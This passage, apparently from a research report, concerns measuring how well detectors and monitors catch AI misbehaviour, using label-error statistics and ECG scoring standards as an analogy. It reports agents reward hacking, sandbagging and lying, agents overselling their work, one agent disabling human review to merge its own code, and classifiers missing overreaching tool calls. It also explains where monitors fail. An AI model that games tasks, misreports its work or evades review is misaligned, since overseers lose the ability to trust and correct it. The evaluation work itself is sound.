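Cooney and colleagues had a language model recheck the labels on Llama 3.3 70B's harm pressure choices in Liars' Bench. Its labels differed from 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest ones. If all those differences were labelling errors, 66% of the examples labelled as lies (a = 0.66) and 13% of those labelled honest (b = 0.13) would actually be lies, and a perfect detector would score 0.77. The probe that Goyal and colleagues trained scored 0.49 on these examples. Random labelling errors would pull a skilled detector's score towards 0.5 but not all the way there, so the probe's failure on this type of lie is probably real.

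The fine-tuned detectors' results are harder to interpret. GPT-5 disagreed with the human annotator on 12 of 65 examples, or 18%. If 18% of each label were wrong at random, the measured AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 on new types of lie would correspond to a true AUROC of 0.82 to 0.90. However, errors at that rate would also limit any detector's measured AUROC to about 0.82, and these detectors reached 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on.

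The labelling errors may follow a pattern within each setting, such as counting every switch to the user's opinion as a lie. That would reconcile these numbers, because a detector can learn the pattern in one setting but can't use it in the next. The annotator checked too few examples to confirm this. If it is true, the 0.95 overstates how well the detectors recognise lies, and the low scores on new types partly reflect labels that mean different things in different settings.

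Fine-tuned language models, small neural probes and linear probes all lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar types of lie, in datasets of true and false statements from different teams. Whether or not every label is correct, a developer who has tested a detector only on instructed lies about geography has little reason to trust it on denials of dangerous knowledge.

These failures don't show that models lack a general internal signal of lying, because a detector could miss such a signal if its training data contained an easier clue, such as an instruction to deceive or a reply that begins with "no". A fairer test would remove those clues from both the training and test data, for example by pairing each false denial with an honest one in the same words.

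## Scoring with wrong or missing labels

Wrong labels can make a lie detector look less accurate than it is, and they also distort the measured sensitivity and false positive rate for other classes of misbehaviour. In live use, most runs have no label, which is harder to fix than wrong labels.

### Misbehaviour hidden among the benign runs

METR estimates that 6% of the runs it presumes benign in MALT are mislabelled. Among 1,000 such runs, 60 would contain misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. A detector with a true sensitivity of 87% and a true false positive rate of 5% would flag 52 of these, along with 47 of the 940 runs that really are benign. The tester would count all 99 flags as false alarms, so the false positive rate would appear to be 9.9%, about twice the true figure. A perfect detector would flag only the 60 mislabelled runs, but would appear to have a false positive rate of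 6%.

If a share u of the runs labelled benign contain the behaviour, then

apparent false positive rate = us + (1 − u)f.

The error also makes the calculated PPV too low. At a 1% base rate, the detector's PPV is 15%, but a tester who used the 9.9% figure would calculate 8%.

This assumes that the detector catches unnoticed instances as often as known ones. It probably catches them less often, because whatever made the annotators miss them may make the detector miss them too. If the detector caught none of the 60, its false positive rate would appear to be 4.7%, slightly lower than the true rate.

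Benign runs can also be mislabelled as hacks. If they make up 10% of the runs labelled as hacks, the same detector's sensitivity appears to be 79%, because it correctly does not flag most of them.

A tester who rereads only the 99 supposed false alarms and corrects their labels will overestimate the detector's sensitivity. Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant analysis. Suppose the truth set also contains 100 correctly labelled hacks, of which the detector caught 87. Rereading moves 52 runs from benign to hack, so the measured sensitivity becomes 139 out of 152, or 91%. But there were 160 hacks in total, so the true sensitivity is 139 out of 160, or 87%. The other eight hacks are still labelled benign, because the detector missed them and nobody reread the runs it didn't flag. To avoid the bias, the tester also has to reread a random sample of the unflagged runs.

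### Agreement and adjudication

Testers often check labels by having two people label the same runs independently. Raw agreement is misleading for rare behaviour, because two annotators who call almost everything benign will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept their own share of positive labels but assigned them at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 runs:

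| | B labels it a hack | B labels it benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labels it a hack | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A labels it benign | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The two labellers agree on 96% of runs. Each called 6% of runs hacks, so by chance they would agree on 0.06² + 0.94², or 88.7%, which gives a κ of 0.65. κ is a fairer summary than the 96%, since they agree on only 40 of the 80 runs that either of them called a hack. If each had called half the runs hacks, the same 96% agreement would give a κ of 0.92.

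Kappa also depends on the base rate. Suppose each annotator recognises 90% of hacks and wrongly labels 5% of benign runs as hacks, and their errors are independent. Their kappa would be 0.72 on a truth set that is half hacks and 0.13 on one that is 1% hacks, although their skill is the same. Publishing the table of counts avoids this ambiguity. No measure of agreement can show that the annotators are right, because two people who misread the definition in the same way could agree perfectly.

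When annotators disagree, a third person usually adjudicates. With the same two annotators and 10,000 runs, 100 of them hacks, the adjudicator would have about 960 disagreements to settle. Even if the adjudicator got every one right, the positives in the truth set would be 99 of the 100 hacks plus about 25 benign runs that both annotators called hacks by coincidence, so a fifth of them would be wrong. Fixing this takes little extra work here, because the adjudicator only has to read another 106 runs to check every positive that the annotators agreed on.

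Annotators should also work without seeing a model's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, showed the LLM judge's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this biases the human labels towards the judge's.

### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Without trusted labels, a latent class model can estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement among labellers alone, whether these are people, LLM judges or the detector itself. The model treats the true status of each run as unknown and estimates the base rate together with each labeller's sensitivity and false positive rate.

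The method needs at least three labellers for a single set of runs. Two labellers who answer yes or no can produce four combinations of verdicts. The shares of these combinations add up to 1, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each labeller. Three labellers produce eight combinations, which gives seven independent shares for seven unknowns.

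The basic model assumes conditional independence. Among true instances, knowing that one labeller missed a run must tell us nothing about whether another missed it, and the same must hold for false alarms on benign runs. The covariance between the verdicts of labellers A and B is then

cov(A, B) = p(1 − p)(s_A − f_A)(s_B − f_B).

Under this assumption, all agreement beyond chance comes from the labellers' ability to recognise the behaviour. If some of that agreement comes from shared mistakes, the estimates are wrong.

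Suppose that 30 of 100 hacks are of a kind that all three labellers treat exactly like benign runs, and that each labeller independently catches 90% of the other 70. The verdicts are the same as if there were only 70 hacks, so each labeller's estimated sensitivity is 90%, when the true figure is about 63%. Collecting more runs wouldn't help, because hacks of the missed kind produce the same pattern of verdicts as benign runs.

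Statisticians can add terms for shared errors to a latent class model, but these add unknowns, which require more labellers or more assumptions. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a model of judge scores that allows for shared influences and can recover the judges' quality without trusted labels if its structural assumptions hold. It also cites a proof that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them are wrong at once. Latent class models are therefore useful for spotting an unusually bad labeller, but a poor substitute for some careful human labels.

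### When the detector and the LLM judge make the same mistakes

LLM judges assign many of the labels in recent truth sets, and their mistakes overlap heavily. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of two judges on a panel. The effective number of independent votes among k judges with average correlation r is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which gives 2.2 for the panel of nine. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

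Choosing judges from different companies doesn't seem to make their errors much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one, and that more accurate judges didn't necessarily make more independent errors. Its data were preferences between pairs of answers, so the correlation could be weaker or stronger when judges label agent misconduct.

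*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors made by Jev, a different kind of automated judge. The paper lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause. The judges may therefore have been right in some of these cases and the human label wrong.

Shared errors make a detector look better than it is, but independent errors make it look worse. Suppose an LLM judge labels 1,000 runs, 100 of which are hacks. Both the judge and the detector have a true sensitivity of 80% and a true false positive rate of 5%. The detector's score against the judge's labels would depend on how much their errors overlap:

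| Overlap between the detector and the judge | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 53% | 6.7% |
| Same verdict on a random half of the runs, independent errors on the rest | 77% | 3.4% |
| Same verdict on every run | 100% | 0% |

With partial overlap, the scores happen to be close to the truth, but a tester who has only the judge's labels can't tell which row applies.

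*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same inflation when language models marked each other's test answers. Judges accepted wrong answers that they would also have given, which raised the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own family. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of judge and model against trusted labels. For a detector, that means having people label a random sample of runs, including those where the detector and the judge agree.

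### Correcting the flagged rate

Once a tester knows a detector's error rates, they can estimate how often the behaviour really occurs without knowing which individual runs contain it. A detector flags a share q = sp + f(1 − p) of all runs. Solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges in the same way. With a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.95, the denominator is 0.82:

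| Flagged rate | Calculation | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | (0.07 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.82 | 2.4% |
| 5% | (0.05 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.82 | 0% |
| 4% | (0.04 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.82 | −1.2% |

A negative rate is impossible, so something in the last row must be wrong. Most likely the false positive rate is lower on these runs than it was on the truth set. The tester should find out why, because reporting the result as zero would hide the problem. Wrong labels can also produce a negative rate. A tester who used the inflated false positive rate of 9.9% would calculate a true rate of −3.8% from a flagged rate of 7%.

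Corrected rates can fall below zero when the error rates come from very few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film dataset came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The correction also fails if a detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that handle transactions in live use. In one batch, the LLM judge reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the flagged rate is zero, the corrected rate can't be above zero, whatever the error rates are.

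The correction matters most when the raw rate is low, as it is for most misbehaviour. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those rates, the correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged, because at that level the misses and false alarms cancel out.

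#### How precise the corrected rate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval for the corrected rate. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it uses this variance:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

Here n is the number of runs the detector searched, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of benign runs and true instances used to measure its error rates. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies in language models, accounts for the same sources of uncertainty by resampling its human-labelled data along with the test results.

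If the detector flagged 700 of 10,000 new runs, and its error rates were estimated from MALT's 1,014 reviewed benign runs and 98 reward hacks, the corrected rate of reward hacking would be 2.4%, with an interval of 0.6% to 4.1%. About 86% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so labelling more benign runs would narrow the interval more than running the detector on more new runs, which would barely change it.

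Having people label 1,112 of the new runs, chosen at random, would give a more precise estimate than using the same number of labels to correct the detector. If they found the behaviour in 2.4% of those runs, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points, roughly half as wide. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. For every judge, using the human labels directly gave a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge.

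The correction is still worthwhile if the labelled set already exists or the detector raises very few false alarms. With a false positive rate of 0.4% instead of 5%, the margin of error in this example would fall to about 0.6 points.

#### Labels from a different mix of runs

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, adds the average difference between the human labels and the detector's verdicts to the flagged rate. It works well if the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs being measured, but truth sets usually contain far more misbehaviour than ordinary use. On MALT's reviewed benign runs and reward hacks, the detector flags 12.2% of runs, while 8.8% are labelled as reward hacks. Subtracting this 3.4-point difference from a flagged rate of 7% gives 3.6% instead of 2.4%.

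The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this problem, as Lee and colleagues show, because it doesn't assume equal base rates. It does assume that the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one set of runs to the other, and that assumption often fails when a tester compares two AI systems. Suppose models A and B both reward hack in 2% of runs, but the detector's false positive rate is 5% on A's runs and 7% on B's. If the tester measures the error rates on A and uses them for both models, the corrected rates are 2% for A and 4.4% for B, so B appears to reward hack more than twice as often as A.

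Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case when LLM judges marked biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but by one judge's raw verdicts it was 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed this confident mistake, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

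The main cause was a weak judge. The correction divides by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so any mismatch in the error rates distorts the result more as J shrinks. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. An improved version of prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, at least recovered the right sign. As J falls towards zero, this method gives less weight to the judge and more to the human labels. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the two, and making weaker claims if J is low or the difference is large.

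### When people review only the flagged runs

Suppose a company runs a detector on 100,000 agent runs. The detector flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm 400 of them. The PPV is 40%, but the sensitivity is unknown, because nobody has looked for misbehaviour in the other 99,000 runs.

The reviewers then check 500 random unflagged runs and find nothing. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of unflagged runs could still contain the behaviour. That would be about 594 missed cases, and the sensitivity would be 400 out of 994, or about 40%. Checking more runs raises this lower limit:

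| Unflagged runs checked, with no misbehaviour found | Missed cases could be as many as | Sensitivity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 594 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 99 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 93% |

If the check of 500 runs had found one case, the best estimate would be 198 missed cases, because each checked run stands for 198 unflagged ones. The sensitivity would then be 67%, with a lower limit of about 30%. A tester who counted only the one case as missed would calculate 400 out of 401, or 99.8%. Medical researchers call this error verification bias. It arises when patients with a positive test are much more likely than others to get the definitive examination.

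Reviewers may prefer to check runs that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. This helps them find examples and improve the detector, but it leaves fewer checks for the other unflagged runs. Suppose they check 300 of the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged runs and find six cases, which suggests about 100 in that group. They also check 200 of the other 94,000 and find none, but there could still be up to 1,410 cases among those runs. The sensitivity could be as low as about 21%.

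### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI's March 2026 disclosure shows how hard this is at scale. The company uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read its staff's sessions with coding agents, including the reasoning traces. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the detector had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers conduct such as coherent scheming.

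The absence of top-level alerts shows that such alerts are extremely rare, but not that scheming is. A small random check of unflagged runs can't show that either. If reviewers read 500 unflagged runs out of 30 million and found no scheming, the detector could still have missed 180,000 cases. To show that it had missed no more than 1,000, they would have to read about 90,000 transcripts, also without finding any.

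OpenAI instead compared the detector's flags with reports from its employees. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the detector flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others that might have gone unreported. This evidence is useful because people may notice different things from the detector. If the reported cases were a random sample of all misbehaviour, the share flagged would estimate sensitivity. With 20 reports, all flagged, the true sensitivity could be as low as 86%.

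But employees are more likely to report conspicuous conduct, which is probably also easier for a detector to catch. If an agent quietly weakened a piece of code and neither the employee nor the detector noticed, the incident would be missing from the comparison. The additional incidents show that the employees' reports were incomplete, but the detector may have missed incidents too.

The deliberate tests could provide another estimate, since staff know which sessions contain planted misconduct, but only for the kinds of misconduct they thought to plant. The PPV should exclude planted cases. If 600 of 1,000 alerts came from tests and reviewers confirmed 100 of the other 400, the PPV in ordinary use would be 25%, but including the tests would raise it to 70%.

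### Transluce's study of coding sessions

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published the study of 8,600 real coding sessions mentioned earlier. An LLM judge checked the sessions for overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and for weakening or evading review. Some sessions came from Transluce's own work and the rest from open-source developers, through the *SWE-chat* dataset. Transluce found severe evasion of review in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

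The judge, Claude Opus 5, followed a detailed rubric for each behaviour. For overselling, it had to list the agent's claims, compare each with the tool outputs, and decide whether a reasonable user would be misled. A claim could count as overselling even if nothing contradicted it, for example if the agent reported that tests had passed but never ran them. The judge did not have to prove that the agent meant to mislead.

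A severe case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences. In one, an agent switched off the human review requirement, merged its own code into the main branch, and switched the requirement back on.

The judge also marked a verdict as a "tough call" if the arguments on each side were about equally strong, so that repeated judging would split about evenly. In one such case, an agent listed a new menu link as verified when it could not see the page, although it had written the link and the deployment had succeeded. Forcing these cases into yes or no makes the labels look more certain than they are. A tester can instead calculate the rate twice, once counting all the tough calls as misbehaviour and once counting none. However, a judge that misunderstands the rubric may not recognise that a case is difficult.

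While refining the rubrics, Transluce had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, challenge every case that the judge called severe. The second model made the best argument that the behaviour was absent and then decided whether to overturn the verdict. Staff reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics. This kind of check reduces false alarms but can't find misses, because it excludes the sessions that the judge cleared. A model from another company may also share many of the judge's mistakes.

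The Rogan-Gladen correction shows how much the remaining errors could matter. The sensitivities and false positive rates below are hypothetical:

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | True rate implied by 1.9% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 3.8% |

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) treats its measured rate of 10.91% as a minimum because its judges wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of cases and missed many more. That argument is much weaker for a measured rate of 1.9%, because a false positive rate of 1.5% could account for most of the flags.

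Still, the rates of severe cases are probably too low for the behaviours Transluce defined. The team counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, and found it hard to catch agents that misled users by leaving something out. Many sessions also had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions where evasion was possible must be higher than 1.9%.

### Claude Code's auto mode

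Anthropic has published several miss rates for the classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's tool calls in auto mode, and the test cases came from different places:

| Dangerous actions | How Anthropic obtained them | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | an employee refused the action, or somebody flagged it afterwards | 17% |
| 1,000 attempts to leak data | synthetic | 5.7% |
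| 1,053 dangerous commands | planted in permission prompts during a study | 11% |
| Attacks inserted into real coding sessions | written by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to find weaknesses | 12%, then 7% after improvements |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the only one of these figures that comes from real misbehaviour. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't explicitly approved overwriting the project's history. The label in such cases depends on how the annotator interprets the request.

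The 52 cases also suffer from verification bias, because they include only actions that somebody noticed. The later study shows how large this bias can be. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier allowed only six of the commands that the testers refused.

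The classifier therefore missed 6 of the 143 commands that people refused (4%) and 110 of the 910 that they approved (12%). A truth set built only from refused commands would have given a miss rate of 4% instead of the true 11% across both groups. Real employees may be more careful than paid testers, but if they also tend to notice the easier cases, the classifier's miss rate on all real overreach is above the 17% measured on the 52. The same bias could explain part of OpenAI's perfect match with its employees' reports.

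The classifier's false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls means it blocked 40 calls. Unless staff had first removed every dangerous call, some of these blocks may have been correct. If ten of the 10,000 calls were dangerous and the classifier blocked eight of them, the actual false positive rate would be about 0.3%.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode prevents harm, which is plausible given the study with testers.

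But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline caught 63 harmful ones in each. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm was equally common. The pipeline might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode simply because those sessions run longer. To compare the two modes fairly, Anthropic would need to grade a random sample of all sessions in each.

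## Comparing detectors across studies

METR's best detector of reward hacking has an AUROC of 0.96, Claude Opus 5 found 72.64% of the hacking commands in HackBench, and Anthropic's classifier misses 17% of real overreach. We can't put these figures in order, because the studies behind them differ in nearly everything that affects a score:

| Study and test | Unit scored | Classes | Source of labels | Negatives | Base rate in the test | Measure |
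|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, MALT | whole run | reward hacking; sandbagging | human review; for most sandbagging, the instruction to sandbag | reviewed benign runs | 9% for reward hacking, about 60% for sandbagging | AUROC; sensitivity at a 5% false positive rate |
| *Aligning Autoresearch*, HackBench | single command | reward hacking | mostly hacks that a model inserted, with human checks | other commands in the same runs | typically one command in a few hundred | F1, averaged over runs |
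| Yang and colleagues, AutoMonitor-Bench | single answer | safety violations; sycophancy; specification gaming | a different method for each class | benign answers to the same tasks | 50% | miss rate and false alarm rate |
| Deshpande and colleagues, TRACE | whole transcript | reward hacking, in 54 types | the model that wrote the transcripts, then three engineers | synthetic benign transcripts | 52% | macro F1 |
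| OpenAI, intervention tests | one run | influence of a planted hint or other change | behaviour with and without the change | runs without the change, or without the target answer | depends on the model under test | g-mean² |
| Goyal and colleagues, Liars' Bench | one reply | several types of lie | contradiction with the model's neutral answers | honest replies | varies, such as 22% for Qwen's denials of knowledge | AUROC |
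| Anthropic, auto mode | one tool call | actions beyond what the user authorised | employees' refusals and later flags | 10,000 ordinary tool calls | none, because the two error rates come from separate sets | miss rate and false positive rate |

The differences in the last column are enough on their own to make a ranking unreliable, because one detector can get different scores on the same runs depending on the metric. METR's detector has an AUROC of 0.96 on MALT's mix of reward hacks and benign runs. At a sensitivity of 87% and a false positive rate of 5%, it would have a balanced accuracy of 0.91, a g-mean² of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.73 on those runs.

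Two studies can also use the same data but run different tests. *RH-Detect* reuses runs from MALT, but it defines reward hacking more broadly and has a base rate of 50%, compared with 9% in MALT. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for sabotage and deception, groups two of the seven Liars' Bench settings under the name "Liars' Bench" and puts two more in a separate group. It also continues each conversation with follow-up questions. A probe's score on this version therefore isn't comparable with the scores Goyal and colleagues report.

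### Two scores for gaming a task

METR's best detector, GPT-5, caught 87% of the reward hacks in MALT. In AutoMonitor-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 caught 90% of the specification gaming, which is roughly the same behaviour, so DeepSeek-V3 is slightly better by sensitivity alone.

The false positive rates are 5% for GPT-5 and 65% for DeepSeek-V3, so a fair comparison first needs GPT-5's sensitivity at a 65% false positive rate. METR's AUROC of 0.96 for GPT-5 gives a lower bound. A ROC curve never falls, so if GPT-5's sensitivity at that rate is t, the area under its curve is at most 0.65t + 0.35. For the area to be 0.96, t must be at least 0.94, so GPT-5 would catch at least 94% of MALT's reward hacks at DeepSeek-V3's false positive rate.

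This still doesn't show that GPT-5 is the better detector, because MALT may be the easier test. Its benign runs are mostly ordinary work, whereas the benign answers in AutoMonitor-Bench come from tasks with the same planted temptation as the bad ones. The labelling rules also differ, and METR's prompt defines the behaviour, unlike the basic prompt in AutoMonitor-Bench. The gap could come from the prompts, the runs or the models.

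To separate these explanations, somebody would have to run both models with the same prompt on both truth sets. Only two of those four results exist, because METR tested only OpenAI and Anthropic models on MALT, and Yang and colleagues publish exact class figures for only four detectors, which don't include GPT-5.

### A shared truth set for heartbeats

Developers of heart-rhythm detectors faced this problem decades ago. These detectors label each beat in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In *Evaluating ECG Analyzers*, Moody calls comparisons between systems meaningless unless all were tested on the same data, because performance depends so strongly on the recordings. He helped produce most of the databases the field now shares.

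The best known is the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, from 1980. It contains 48 half-hour recordings of 47 people, taken from more than 4,000 long recordings made at a Boston hospital between 1975 and 1979. According to PhysioNet, which distributes the database, its developers picked 23 recordings at random to represent routine use. They chose the other 25 to include rare but clinically important rhythms, some of them because they were likely to be difficult for a detector. The base rate of abnormal beats is therefore partly a design choice, like the base rate of misbehaviour in AI truth sets.

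#### How cardiologists labelled the beats

A simple detector first marked every beat it found as normal. Two cardiologists then worked independently on identical paper charts, adding beats the detector had missed, deleting false detections and relabelling abnormal beats. A program compared the two sets of labels beat by beat and highlighted every discrepancy, which the team resolved by consensus. Another program checked the results for consistency and located the ten longest and ten shortest gaps between beats in each recording, where a missing or extra beat was most likely.

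This procedure shares a weakness with the AI truth sets. Both cardiologists started from the same draft, so if both overlooked an abnormal beat that the draft called normal, comparing their labels would not have revealed it. The check on gaps would find a missing beat but not necessarily a mislabelled one. Even so, by June 2010 users of the database had found only 23 individual errors among about 109,000 beat labels. Besides these, every beat with a particular conduction fault in one recording had been labelled normal. Rhythm labels, which describe longer stretches of the recording, needed more substantial revision.

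Agreement is lower for some kinds of beat. *VitalDB Arrhythmia Database*, a newer collection of recordings from surgery, reports that 45 of its 482 cases (9.3%) needed a decision by the full committee. Cohen's kappa was 0.94 for beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart and 0.90 for abnormal beats that start above them, which are harder to recognise. Both kappa values measure agreement between the first labels and the final consensus, so they may overstate how well two independent annotators would agree.

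#### How EC57 matches and counts

The scoring rules are in *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST-segment measurement algorithms* (1998), a US standard from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), usually called EC57. AAMI issued the current edition in 2012 and reaffirmed it in 2020, but the 1998 edition contains the main procedure.

The detector has the first five minutes of each recording to adjust to the patient, and the tester scores the rest. The tester matches each beat the detector reports to a labelled beat within 150 milliseconds. Unmatched labelled beats count as misses, and unmatched reported beats count as false detections. The tester also converts all beat labels to five classes: normal, ventricular, supraventricular, fusion of normal and ventricular, and paced or unclassifiable.

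The result is a table of counts. For an invented recording with only normal and ventricular beats, it might look like this:

| Cardiologists' label | Detector: normal | Detector: ventricular | Detector: no beat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,938 | 9 | 3 | 1,950 |
| Ventricular | 3 | 45 | 2 | 50 |
| No beat | 5 | 1 | | 6 |

The detector found 1,995 of the 2,000 beats, a sensitivity of 99.8% for beats of any kind. For ventricular beats, its sensitivity was 90% (45 of 50) and its positive predictivity, the field's name for PPV, was 82% (45 of 55). Almost a fifth of the ventricular alarms were false, which the overall sensitivity does not show.

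Testers must report these figures for every recording as well as for the whole database, so that an average doesn't hide the detector's failure on one patient. They summarise the results twice, once by pooling all the beats and once by giving each recording equal weight. The reference program prints the counts beside each rate, so readers can't mistake an empty class for a perfect score or a zero. In a sample output from PhysioNet's *WFDB Software Package 10.6.2*, the sensitivity for finding beats is "100.00% (74/74)", while the sensitivity for ventricular beats is a dash followed by "(0/0)".

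Several other rules in EC57 close loopholes. Testers can't alter the reference labels, except to install corrections from the database's suppliers. If a detector suspends its analysis because a recording is noisy, the report must include the beats it missed during the pause. *RH-Detect* was more lenient and left out long transcripts. Under a rule like EC57's, it would have to report the number of hacks in those transcripts alongside the score.

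The standard also separates the developer's job from the tester's. The detector's output goes into a file in a fixed format, and a public program compares that file with the reference labels. According to PhysioNet, testers must use this program for the beat-by-beat comparison to comply with the standard. Moody explains that this allows independent testing without the developer disclosing the algorithm or the tester disclosing the recordings.

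Moody and Mark credit the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database and a similar one from the American Heart Association with encouraging manufacturers to compete on measured performance (*The impact of the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*, 2001). By then, about 500 sites had used MIT-BIH. Comparisons still go wrong when researchers don't follow the common procedure. Khalaf and Mohammed found that papers using MIT-BIH disagree on how many beats it contains because they interpret the annotation files differently.

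### What doesn't carry over to AI misbehaviour

METR and the judge in *BAITBENCH* could give opposite labels to the same abandoned exploit, whereas cardiologists largely agree on what a ventricular beat is. A heartbeat also happens at a particular moment, so a window of 150 milliseconds is enough to decide whether a detector found it. A hack can be spread over many commands, so a window like that would not settle whether a flag in the middle is correct.

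A detector's rank on MALT may not hold for agents that write like GPT-6 Astra. All the transcripts in MALT come from models available by October 2025, and OpenAI has since found that Astra describes its workarounds less explicitly than GPT-5.6 Sol. Language models change every few months, so their transcripts may become outdated much sooner than heart recordings. Recordings from the 1970s can still be used to test new heart detectors because human hearts work the same way now.

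Publishing the truth set also causes a problem, because public transcripts may end up in the training data of later language models. A prompted detector might then recognise a run and its label, and an agent might learn which behaviour gets flagged.

The reporting rules are easier to borrow. A tester can publish counts for every class and for every model that produced runs, much as EC57 requires counts for every patient. This would be useful for MALT, where the hacks and the benign runs come from different mixes of models. Moody describes a stress test that adds measured amounts of noise to clean recordings, so that testers can separate the effect of noise from the difficulty of the recording. METR did something similar when it rewrote reasoning traces and scored the same runs again.

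### Comparing two detectors on the same runs

In a fair comparison, both detectors receive the same parts of the same runs and the same published definition of the behaviour. The tester sets each detector's threshold on separate benign runs so that both have the same false positive rate, then checks that the rates are still equal on the test runs. Detectors that output only yes or no can't be adjusted this way, so the choice between them may depend on how serious each kind of error is.

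Using the same runs also allows a sharper statistical test. Suppose detector A catches 80 of 100 reward hacks and detector B catches 88:

| | B catches it | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A catches it | 78 | 2 |
| A misses it | 10 | 10 |

The 88 runs on which the detectors agree give no information about which is better. McNemar's test uses the other 12. If A and B were equally sensitive, each of those 12 runs would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would be

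2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 3.9%.

This is fairly good evidence that B is more sensitive. But the totals would also be 80 and 88 if A alone caught 10 hacks and B alone caught 18. Two equally sensitive detectors would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time, so the evidence would be weak. If the two results came from different sets of 100 hacks, the figure would be about 12%. Readers who see only "80%" and "88%" can't tell which calculation applies.

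The tester should repeat McNemar's test on the benign runs to compare false alarms. The test doesn't work for PPV, because each detector flags a different set of runs and the two percentages have different denominators. Like the rule of three, McNemar's test assumes that the runs are independent.

The simplest way to make such comparisons possible is to publish each detector's score for every run, with the run's identifier, as heart-rhythm researchers do for every beat. Anyone who later tests a new detector on those runs could compare it with the old one without running the old one again. METR has already published most of MALT's transcripts, so developers could start with those.

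#### Held-out cases

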